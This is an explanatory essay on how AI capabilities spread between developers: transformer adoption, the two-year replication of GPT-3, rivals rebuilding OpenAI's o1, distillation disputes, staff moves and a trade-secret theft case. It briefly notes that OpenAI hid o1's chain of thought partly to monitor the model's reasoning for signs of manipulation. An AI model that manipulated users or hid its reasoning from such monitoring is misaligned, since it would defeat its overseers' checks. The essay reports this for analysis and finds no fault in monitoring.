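Researchers as a whole took years to switch to the transformer. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify computational linguistics papers on the preprint server arXiv from their titles and abstracts alone. The share built on recurrent networks fell from 43 percent in 2016 to 7 percent in 2022, while the share built on transformers rose from zero to 47 percent.

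These shares are approximate, partly because many abstracts do not name an architecture. When two people labelled about 100 abstracts by whether the method relied on recurrence, the automatic labels matched their final labels 74 percent of the time, and 88 percent of the time among papers clearly about modelling sequences. Errors of that size could move the shares by several points, but they are very unlikely to have produced a reversal this large.

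Some of the decline in recurrent networks might have happened without the transformer. The share of papers that took recurrence for granted peaked in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the transformer paper. Other researchers were also trying to eliminate step-by-step processing. Two of their designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens in parallel. The field would probably still have moved towards parallel designs, though perhaps less effective ones.

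Pretrained models also took time to become the norm. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten conferences for the phrase "language model" and its common abbreviations. In mid-2020, 21 months after BERT, 35 percent of papers contained one of these terms. The share grew by about 5 percentage points per conference and reached 84 percent at the end of 2023. A paper can mention language models without using them, so the share that relied on pretrained models was presumably lower throughout.

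Zhang and colleagues find that adoption has sped up over the decades. High-impact names that first appeared in 2001–2003 took 12 years on average to cross the study's high-impact threshold, while those from 2019–2021 took 2.4 years. Much of this difference comes from the method, which, like Trišović's, leaves out recent names that rise slowly. The data end in 2022, so a name from 2021 could take two years at most. BERT became high-impact in its first year, a result that does not depend on the comparison between periods.

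An adoption curve rises slowly partly because it includes people with no urgent reason to change, such as a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on recurrent networks. Developers of the largest models switched sooner and more completely. Of the language models publicly documented by June 2023, Cottier and colleagues examined the ten that had used the most training compute, all of which are transformers.

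Cottier and colleagues also recorded which of 26 innovations each model used and which company had introduced each one. Google's innovations, excluding those from its sister laboratory DeepMind, were adopted 55 times, compared with 19 for OpenAI's and 13 for Meta's. They advise particular caution with these counts because their choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary and papers do not always state which methods they used. The list also divides some ideas finely, with five entries coming from two Google papers, the original transformer paper and the one on generating Wikipedia articles. Dividing the ideas differently would change the totals, but Google's lead is wide enough that it would probably remain.

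Google led in ideas, but other companies used them too. Six of the ten models came from companies outside Google's parent, Alphabet. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the developers, and three of the six models were Chinese: Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Huawei's PanGu-Σ and Inspur's Yuan 1.0.

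## GPT-3 and the two years it took to replicate

The transformer spread quickly among specialists partly because anyone with a few GPUs could test it. GPT-3 spread much more slowly. On May 28, 2020, OpenAI published a paper with the model's design and training settings, but 23 months passed before another developer, Meta, announced that it had deliberately reproduced the model.

### A familiar design at a new scale

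GPT-3 was new mainly in its size. It had 175 billion parameters, while OpenAI's previous language model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. At that size, the model could often do a new task from an instruction and a few examples in its prompt, whereas developers usually had to fine-tune earlier models for each task. In January 2020, before GPT-3's release, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and compute grow. The capability idea was that training a known design with far more compute would produce broad abilities.

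Few people outside the field noticed the paper at first. OpenAI wrote it in a deliberately low-key style and skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Interest took off in July, when people with early access to OpenAI's paid service posted demonstrations online, including some of GPT-3 writing working code. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's 2022 thesis on how AI researchers share their work, reports that tweets mentioning the model rose from almost none on July 12 to about 900 every three hours around July 20. July is therefore a better date than May for the wider field's recognition of GPT-3, although some specialists had understood the result sooner.

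### Nine case studies

In the Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier traced GPT-3's replication through case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models. Seven of the nine met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which requires that the model use at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, learn by predicting the next piece of text, and use its whole network for every prediction. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, did not meet the definition but seemed to come from failed efforts to build such a model. A broader but less detailed survey found 13 models that met the definition by September 2022.

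Cottier distinguishes four ways a model or method can end up in more than one place. Two are replication, with its 2 percent margin, and multiple discovery. The third is open publication, in which the original developer makes the model or method public or permits someone else to. The fourth is incremental research, in which a second developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. He set aside leaks and theft because he found no sign of either, though a successful theft might leave no sign.

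Before Meta replicated GPT-3 with OPT-175B, developers usually arrived at similar models through incremental research. Cottier found nine such models from this period, and their developers released none of the weights. A company that could afford to copy GPT-3 generally preferred to build something better, or something for a market OpenAI served poorly. The Korean company Naver, for example, trained a Korean-language model.

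| Model | Developer | Training finished (mostly estimates) | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
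| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar on benchmarks |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar |

The often-quoted two years is therefore only the time it took for a developer that wanted to copy GPT-3 to succeed and say so. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, although it kept the model private for another year. Several other companies had comparable models after 12 to 15 months. Anyone who wanted to download the weights of such a model had to wait about two years.

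### Meta's replica

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the replica at Meta. They took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training, and ran the job on 992 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. The work was still difficult. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines in two months. Several times the model's error rose sharply during training, and the engineers had to resume from a saved copy with a lower learning rate.

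Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the trained model. Training finished in January 2022, so Meta must have started in the autumn of 2021, about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Most of the lag therefore came before the project began, and another four months passed between the end of training and publication. A company with Meta's resources could probably have finished much sooner if it had wanted to, but it would have paid more and used less mature software.

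It is debatable whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3. Its average accuracy was about 2 percent lower on 14 benchmarks, so it barely met the study's threshold, which Cottier had chosen partly because Meta's researchers called the two models comparable. Across 16 tasks, Zhang and colleagues report roughly equal results on ten and worse results on three. OPT's averages were somewhat lower when prompts included examples, which was GPT-3's most distinctive use. Many practitioners complained that OPT was much worse in everyday use. After readers of the study pointed this out, Cottier wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. If it doesn't count, a matched replication took at least 23 months. This matters less for the spread of the capability, because other developers already had models that were at least as good.

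### Why the copy cost less

The study estimates that OPT's final training run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's. The table gives 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
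| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for most of the saving. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, while Meta trained OPT on the A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed and, in the version Meta used, two and a half times the memory. Yet in 2022 the two chips cost about the same to rent. Cottier concludes that the A100 could be up to six times more efficient for this job. Training OPT also took about a quarter as much energy as training GPT-3, 324 megawatt-hours compared with 1,287, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the BigScience collaboration's paper on its own model. Meta's researchers reported a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but part of that reduction came from cleaner electricity.

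Meta also needed less trial and error because OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Finding good values takes many test runs, and Cottier estimates that publishing them saves a follower 8 percent of its total compute cost, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 20 percent.

Skill affects the bill too. Cottier models the total cost of compute as

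B = K × Q × c × D / U

Here Q is the compute for the final run, and c is the list price of renting enough hardware for one operation at full speed. K is the total compute, including experiments, as a multiple of the final run. D is the fraction of the list price the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the hardware's peak speed its engineers achieve. For GPT-3's compute on A100s, Q × c is about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory that owns its hardware might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, so the same model would cost it about $8.6 million.

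He concluded from this model that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it. He was 70 percent confident that these conclusions were roughly right. Compute and expertise were therefore partly interchangeable, and some teams that lacked the money to replicate GPT-3 would have had enough if they had been more experienced.

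Two months before Meta's announcement, DeepMind published a better balance between model size and training data, which made an exact copy of GPT-3 look wasteful. DeepMind derived this balance from a new scaling law that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D (a different D from the one above).

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss (L) of about 2.00. The data term contributes 0.25 to L and the size term only 0.06, so the model was too large for the amount of text it trained on. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens reaches the same L. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so it falls from 3.15 × 10²³ to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier estimated that the final training run would cost about $290,000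 on a developer's own hardware. Equal L does not guarantee equal skill at every task, but the estimate suggests that reaching GPT-3's level of ability became roughly forty times cheaper in two years.

### What held developers back

Compute was a bigger obstacle than expertise. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 81. For GPT-3, compute cost about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. But salaries are a poor measure of how scarce experienced engineers are, because a company may be unable to hire them at any normal wage. All the developers that succeeded had both money and experienced staff, or partners who did, so the effects of the two cannot be cleanly separated using these cases.

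The best evidence that compute limited replication comes from EleutherAI, an independent research collective. It formed to replicate GPT-3, had almost no money, and received free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave. Chips were scarce, and its model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters and used about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Its lead developer estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group had enough skill and lacked only the GPUs. Cottier thought this too optimistic, since a team that has never attempted a run of that size does not know what will go wrong. BLOOM's developers got further because French state agencies gave them a computing grant of about €3 million.

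Google and DeepMind lacked only the conviction that scaling was worth the money, and Google lacked it more. DeepMind had begun scaling up language models in late 2019, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had apparently paid less attention and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Both companies scaled up without needing OpenAI's code or weights.

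This is why Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the strongest accelerator, ahead of donated computing and open-source training software. The ranking is plausible but hard to test. The main evidence is Irving's remark, the opinions of a few other researchers, and the order of events. None of it separates the effect of the paper from the effects of the excitement in July or gossip between laboratories. In any of these cases, the information that mattered most to the strongest rivals fits in a sentence, and a restriction that began in August 2020 would have been too late to keep it from them.

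### The diffusion cascade

Weaker developers needed more than a one-sentence statement of the idea, and much of what they needed came from companies and groups other than OpenAI. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. While one developer keeps a model private, others publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, all of which make the private model easier to reproduce. He rated training software as the most important of these, followed by the details that accumulate across papers.

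The software was mainly Megatron-LM, which Nvidia first released in September 2019. It splits a model too big for one GPU across many. OpenAI never published its own software for this, but in 2021 researchers showed how to use Megatron-LM on thousands of GPUs. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, OPT-175B and BLOOM all relied on it. Nvidia sells GPUs, so it had a commercial interest in making such projects easier.

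Data spread in a similar way. EleutherAI assembled a large text collection called the Pile for its own attempt to replicate GPT-3. That attempt failed, but Meta trained OPT, the replication that came closest, partly on a selection from the Pile. Zhang and colleagues at Meta found the collection full of duplicates and dropped some parts that seemed to make training unstable. Meta also released its code, a logbook of what had gone wrong, and versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers could get the full model on request.

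The cascade probably helped small groups much more than large ones. Cottier estimates that the lack of ready-made open-source code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months but OPT-175B by only two weeks. These estimates are rough. In his summary, he says that copying GPT-3's hyperparameters saved EleutherAI one month, but elsewhere in the study he says two weeks.

### Deliberate delay and independent discovery

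OpenAI and DeepMind both held their papers back. Cottier estimates the delay at four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher, counting from when each paper could have been ready. His best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before publication, and that testing and writing needed about three of those months. Gopher's dates are firmer because DeepMind stated when it trained the model.

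Caution seems to have been part of the motive for both delays. An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper out of concern about advanced AI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but doesn't estimate by how much. The developers acted before outsiders had recognized the result, when staying silent was still enough to keep it from spreading.

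A longer silence would have worked only until someone else reached the same result, which Cottier expected to happen after about six months. He first estimated how early GPT-3 had arrived. Based on the average growth of training compute, a model of its size would have arrived 25 months later. Based on the upper edge of that trend, where the most ambitious projects lie, it would have arrived only two months later. One researcher's opinion implied about 12 months. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 percent to get 11 months. He then lowered the figure to about six because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 and a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising.

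The result doesn't fit well with Gopher's timing. DeepMind took seven months after GPT-3 to produce Gopher, and would hardly have been faster without GPT-3's example. If publication sped DeepMind up by six months, as the study also estimates, Gopher would otherwise have arrived about 13 months after GPT-3. The lower figure also allows for someone finding only the scaling laws, which could have happened sooner. For a working model of GPT-3's quality, a year seems at least as reasonable a guess as six months.

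### A record of 2020 to 2022

Cottier has medium to high confidence in his account of what happened and why, and low to medium confidence in his forecasts and policy conclusions. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. But he got information directly from the developers of only three of the nine models, and many of his numbers could be several times too high or too low. The publication dates are reliable, and the gap in cost between GPT-3 and OPT is too large to be explained by estimation error, but the ranking of causes depends much more on judgment.

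The pace Cottier recorded was also specific to its time. In November 2022, he was 90 percent confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3. In 2026, open-weight developers have usually trailed the leaders by less than a year. He had partly expected this, giving a 70 percent chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders for the next five years and want to share its models. He also thought it more likely than not that such sharing would shrink substantially from late 2027.

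## How methods that developers keep secret reach rivals

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave rivals the model's design and training settings, and Meta copied most of them. Leading developers now tend to show what a new model can do without explaining how they built it. A rival can still work out the method once it knows that the method works, train on the finished model's outputs, hire or talk to people who know the method, or steal files.

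### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI changed what it disclosed about its models with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and fine-tuned with human feedback, details that rivals could have guessed. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" and planned to share more only with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

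Other companies disclose little as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard whose authors include Stanford University researchers, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. That edition used new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain some of the drop, so the low average is more informative than the trend. Companies were most secretive about how people use their models and about training data and compute, the two things in that list that a follower would badly want to know about.

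Google DeepMind has also tightened its publication rules. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of an April 2025 Financial Times report, the company now holds certain papers back for six months and requires several approvals before publication. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, said the aim was to protect the company's lead. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a Norwegian startup doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its protein model, as readily.

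Several Chinese companies, including Baidu, began releasing model weights after DeepSeek released R1's, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can stay competitive. By April 2026, Alibaba and Meta seemed to be leaning away from releasing weights. Even developers that release weights keep some things secret. DeepSeek withheld the data it used to train R1. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), an Interconnects newsletter post written the day after R1's release, treats that data as a crucial part of the method.

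With o1, OpenAI went further and hid part of the model's output. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, but o1 users saw only a summary of it. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, for example for signs of manipulation, and did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. It also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison, who was unhappy with the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning.

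### Rebuilding o1

OpenAI nevertheless revealed a good deal about its method when it released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that the model had learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. It also published several samples of the reasoning. Two charts showed accuracy on the AIME, a math contest, rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. GPT-4o averaged 9.3 percent, o1-preview 44.6 percent and the full o1 74.4 percent.

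OpenAI kept secret the algorithm, the way it scored answers, the training problems and the amount of compute. Rivals knew roughly what to try and had good reason to expect it to work, but they did not have detailed instructions. The first competing models appeared within ten weeks.

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | Chat service with visible reasoning |
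| November 27, 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 76 | Open weights |
| December 19, 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Experimental access for developers |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | Open weights and a paper on the method |

R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on only some tasks. DeepSeek (2024) claimed in its announcement that the model reached o1-preview's level on two mathematics tests, and the scores in *Reasoning Revealed* support this, with 52.5 percent against o1-preview's 44.6 on the AIME and 91.6 against 85.5 on the MATH test. The model was also slightly ahead in programming contests, but it was behind on graduate-level science questions, practical coding tasks and logic puzzles. DeepSeek may have focused on mathematics because a program can check the answers, which makes training easier.

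Alibaba released its model, QwQ, as a 20-gigabyte download under a permissive licence, and Willison's *QwQ* (2024) called it "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work. Google unveiled its model on December 19, according to Silicon Republic's *Google unveils new AI model with 'stronger reasoning capabilities'* (2024), and acknowledged that it still had limitations. Moonshot released its reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to fully match o1-preview, by Cloutier and colleagues' measure.

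Sixty-nine days is very little time, and DeepSeek almost certainly did not start from nothing. It had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, and Alibaba's Qwen team was already using GRPO by September. Both companies probably learned from OpenAI's announcement which of their existing projects deserved more people and chips. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck mentions having heard that OpenAI was secretive about reinforcement learning on chains of thought while wrongly assuming that the other companies already knew about it. This supports the view that, before September 2024, OpenAI's rivals mainly lacked a sense of how well the approach worked.

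University researchers had a harder time reconstructing o1's method. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first 26 days of one team's attempt, which used a four-step procedure. The team guessed that o1 had learned from records of searching.

1. A program explores a tree of possible solutions to a mathematics problem, branching at each step.
2. A separate model scores the individual steps, so that the program can tell promising branches from bad ones.
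3. The researchers turn a path through the tree into one long text that includes wrong turns, the moment of noticing the error, and the correction.
4. They fine-tune a language model on these texts.

A small model trained on 327 such texts scored about 8 points higher on a set of 500 mathematics problems than the same model trained only on direct solutions. Qin and colleagues thought this was the most crucial part of o1 that they had decoded. They did not aim to match o1's performance, which they considered extremely difficult with the information and resources they had.

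The emphasis on search was largely a mistake. Three months after o1-preview, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) still presented search as one of four components of a framework for reproducing o1. The paper lists several public attempts. The earliest, g1, may have been little more than a prompt for an existing model to reflect and propose several solutions, and its developer had not tested the prompt on reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek trained R1's forerunner without a search tree, by rewarding correct final answers. According to Interconnects, researchers had until then been working from "potentially misleading blog posts".

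OpenAI's secrecy hindered academics more than it hindered competitors. A large laboratory could test several guesses about an undisclosed method at scale and keep the one that worked, while a university team had to choose one without knowing whether it would work.

The case also roughly tests a ban on publishing a method after its value has become clear, because OpenAI in effect imposed one on itself. Rivals had partial matches after two months and a strong open-weight model after four. A stricter ban might have delayed them longer, because OpenAI's charts and its mention of reinforcement learning narrowed their search a great deal. A regulator could have asked OpenAI to leave those out, but it could hardly have asked the company to hide that the model was good at mathematics and still let it sell the model.

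OpenAI gained more time before releasing o1-preview than in the two to four months after rivals could see the result. Buck notes that the project, then known as Q*, had existed since at least November 2023, ten months before the release, and during that time rivals had at most rumours of the result. OpenAI must have spent part of that period turning an early result into a product, so the delay was not all deliberate concealment.

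### Two other results that rivals rebuilt

AlphaFold 2 is an older example with clearer dates. In November 2020, DeepMind showed that it could predict the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any competitor. DeepMind outlined the design but did not publish the full method and code until July 2021. By then, a small academic team at the University of Washington had built its own system that was nearly as accurate. Epoch AI puts the lag at seven months or less and considers it a possible example of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one group's success persuades others that the goal is reachable, so they put much more effort into it.

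The academics took seven months, longer than DeepSeek took to respond to o1, but they had far fewer people and less money. They could compete because a protein model of this kind was small enough for a university laboratory to train. Once they had worked out the main ideas, they had enough chips to build a useful system, unlike the universities that tried to copy o1.

A more recent case comes from mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither company described its method in more than general terms. In November 2025, again about four months later, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that it had also solved five of the six. DeepSeek was probably a little further behind than those dates suggest, because the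 problems and their solutions had been online since the summer and it could check its progress against them.

All three groups of followers were skilled and already working on the same subject when they saw the result. Failures to reproduce a striking demonstration rarely appear in papers, so we can learn from these cases how fast the best-prepared followers can be, but little about the average follower.

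### What distillation transfers

A rival can also skip the search for the method and distill the finished model, which then acts as the teacher and the rival's own model as the student. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. L is small when the student assigns a high probability to every token of the teacher's answer. Researchers first defined distillation as training the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token. A company that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the text, so it uses the simpler version above. Epoch AI notes that "distillation" is not quite an accurate name for this version.

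The distillation formula contains the teacher model's answers, but not the reward rules, training problems or failed experiments behind them. The student model picks up behaviour, such as checking a result before stating it, but the student's developer learns very little about the teacher's training method. To go beyond the teacher, that developer still has to work out the reinforcement learning.

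DeepSeek's own distilled models show how much behaviour can transfer. The company fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs, and the *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that the fine-tuned models outperformed the originals. The scores below, in percent, come from Epoch AI, except for o1-preview's, which OpenAI published.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
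|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| o1-preview | Undisclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, a student model with 7 billion parameters beat it on both mathematics tests, MATH and the AIME, but scored 24 points lower on GPQA, the science test. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of its score on the AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it did little better than guessing. A style of working through problems seems to fit into a small model much more easily than broad knowledge does.

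For this reason, estimates of what distillation saves vary widely with the test. Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones and found that distillation raised GPQA scores as much as using several times more pretraining compute would, and MATH scores as much as using hundreds of times more or beyond. Because neither figure describes a model's general ability, Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training process, so a factor of six is at best an upper bound on what distillation saved. Another hint comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the full models. Voters who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

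Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. The evidence is patchy, as Epoch says, because one comparison counts tokens and another counts parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Still, it is hard to dispute that distillation saves compute, and it requires little data. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens. At the $60 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for o1 in January 2025, that many would have cost about $240,000.

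### Getting around hidden reasoning

OpenAI had tried to prevent this by hiding o1's chain of thought. The second *O1 Replication Journey* report (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), from the same Shanghai-based group as Qin, tested how well that protection worked. The group abandoned tree search because it took too many resources, and instead prompted o1 through OpenAI's paid interface to write out long solutions. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, first on detailed step-by-step solutions and then on tens of thousands of samples from o1.

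By November 22, 2024, 71 days after the release of o1-preview, their model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from the same series. The one-problem lead over o1-preview is not meaningful, but the group had reached o1-preview's level in mathematics with ordinary fine-tuning and no new ideas, as they readily admitted. They called the result a "bitter lesson" and published it partly to expose what they saw as a widespread habit of distilling from o1 without disclosing it.

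Their tests in other areas show that copying has side effects. They trained a general Qwen model on about 10,000 question-and-answer pairs based on o1's mathematical reasoning. Its score for overall answer quality on one test rose from 82 to 88, but its score on a test of factual accuracy fell from 69 to 63. It also became somewhat less safe on one of three sets of risky questions.

Hiding o1's reasoning became much less useful once DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 shows its full chain of thought, and its licence allows anyone to train on its outputs. Developers who wanted examples of long reasoning could then get them legally and for free, even if o1's were better.

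### The dispute over distillation

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied during peer review that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. One outside scientist found the rebuttal as convincing as a publication could make it. Another, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure but thought other laboratories' replications supported DeepSeek.

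The denial is hard to check because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The timing and the hidden reasoning make it plausible that R1's main gains came from reinforcement learning, but they do not rule out some use of OpenAI's outputs at an earlier stage.

Anthropic later accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times the number needed to distill R1.

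Distillation is common. OpenAI distills its own large models into cheaper "mini" versions, and researchers often train small models on the outputs of stronger ones. Huang and colleagues, citing OpenAI's terms of use, limited their distillation of o1 to research and did not fully disclose it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a company may distill a rival's model without permission, and on what scale.

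Even if Anthropic is right, distillation alone would probably not let these companies catch up with the leaders. Even with a several-fold saving, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would still be behind, and would still need its own reinforcement learning to make its model reason reliably across many kinds of task.

### Staff moves and informal talk

Employees who move to a rival take with them the parts of a method that outputs do not reveal, such as which experiments failed. Buck guesses that a technical employee of an AI company knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider does not, even though companies keep some projects closed to most staff. By that estimate, a rival would learn a lot by hiring one well-placed engineer.

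Researchers often change employers, sometimes in groups. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, had left with three other leading researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to use AI to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor, and Google's cloud division provides the computing. Google has therefore kept a stake in what its former staff know, whereas a company whose engineers join a competitor keeps none.

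It is less clear that staff moves help followers more than leaders. Epoch AI notes that some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many others move from universities and small laboratories to the richest ones. Higher pay attracts them. A junior researcher earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. Leaders probably gain at least as much knowledge through hiring as they lose when staff leave, although a follower gains more from each secret because it has more left to learn.

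People also share information in conversation, without changing jobs. Buck often hears about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers have occasionally volunteered what seemed to be important proprietary information. Rivals can learn from such rumours that something works, but they are less likely to learn how. Before R1, for instance, there were rumours that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples beforehand. According to Interconnects, it was still unclear how the training worked.

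### Theft

Theft played no visible part in the spread of GPT-3-like models, but it does happen in the industry. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account while developing ties with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that link thousands of them into one supercomputer.

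One employee was able to keep taking sensitive files for about a year. The case is weaker evidence of how training methods spread, because a competitor can use plans for chips and data centers only if it can build them, and no public evidence connects the files to a better model. The verdict also came years after the copying, by which time any method in such files would have been out of date.

What a rival gains from theft depends on which files are stolen. Stolen weights would give it the model's abilities at once, much as an open-weight release would, but it would still have to work out how the model was trained. Stolen code and experiment records would reveal the method, including failed approaches that were never published, but the rival would need the compute to use it.

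### Few secrets or useful months

Buck doubts that the leading companies have much "secret sauce". Buck estimates that working inside one would be about as informative as seeing everything well-connected outsiders see, but 2.5 months earlier, and the median estimate from company employees Buck asked was similar. Buck's main argument is that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Buck can name only a few technical secrets that really mattered, all of them now public. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better balance between model size and training data before DeepMind published it in 2022. OpenAI had reinforcement learning on chains of thought before the others, and it learned early that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself bring massive gains.

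The estimate covers only part of a company's technical lead, because Buck was asking what would help a safety researcher. Such a researcher has little use for the exact mixture of training data or the settings of a large run, which an engineer at a rival company would value highly. Buck also concedes that open-weight developers have probably relied heavily on distillation, which would put their models closer to the frontier than their methods.

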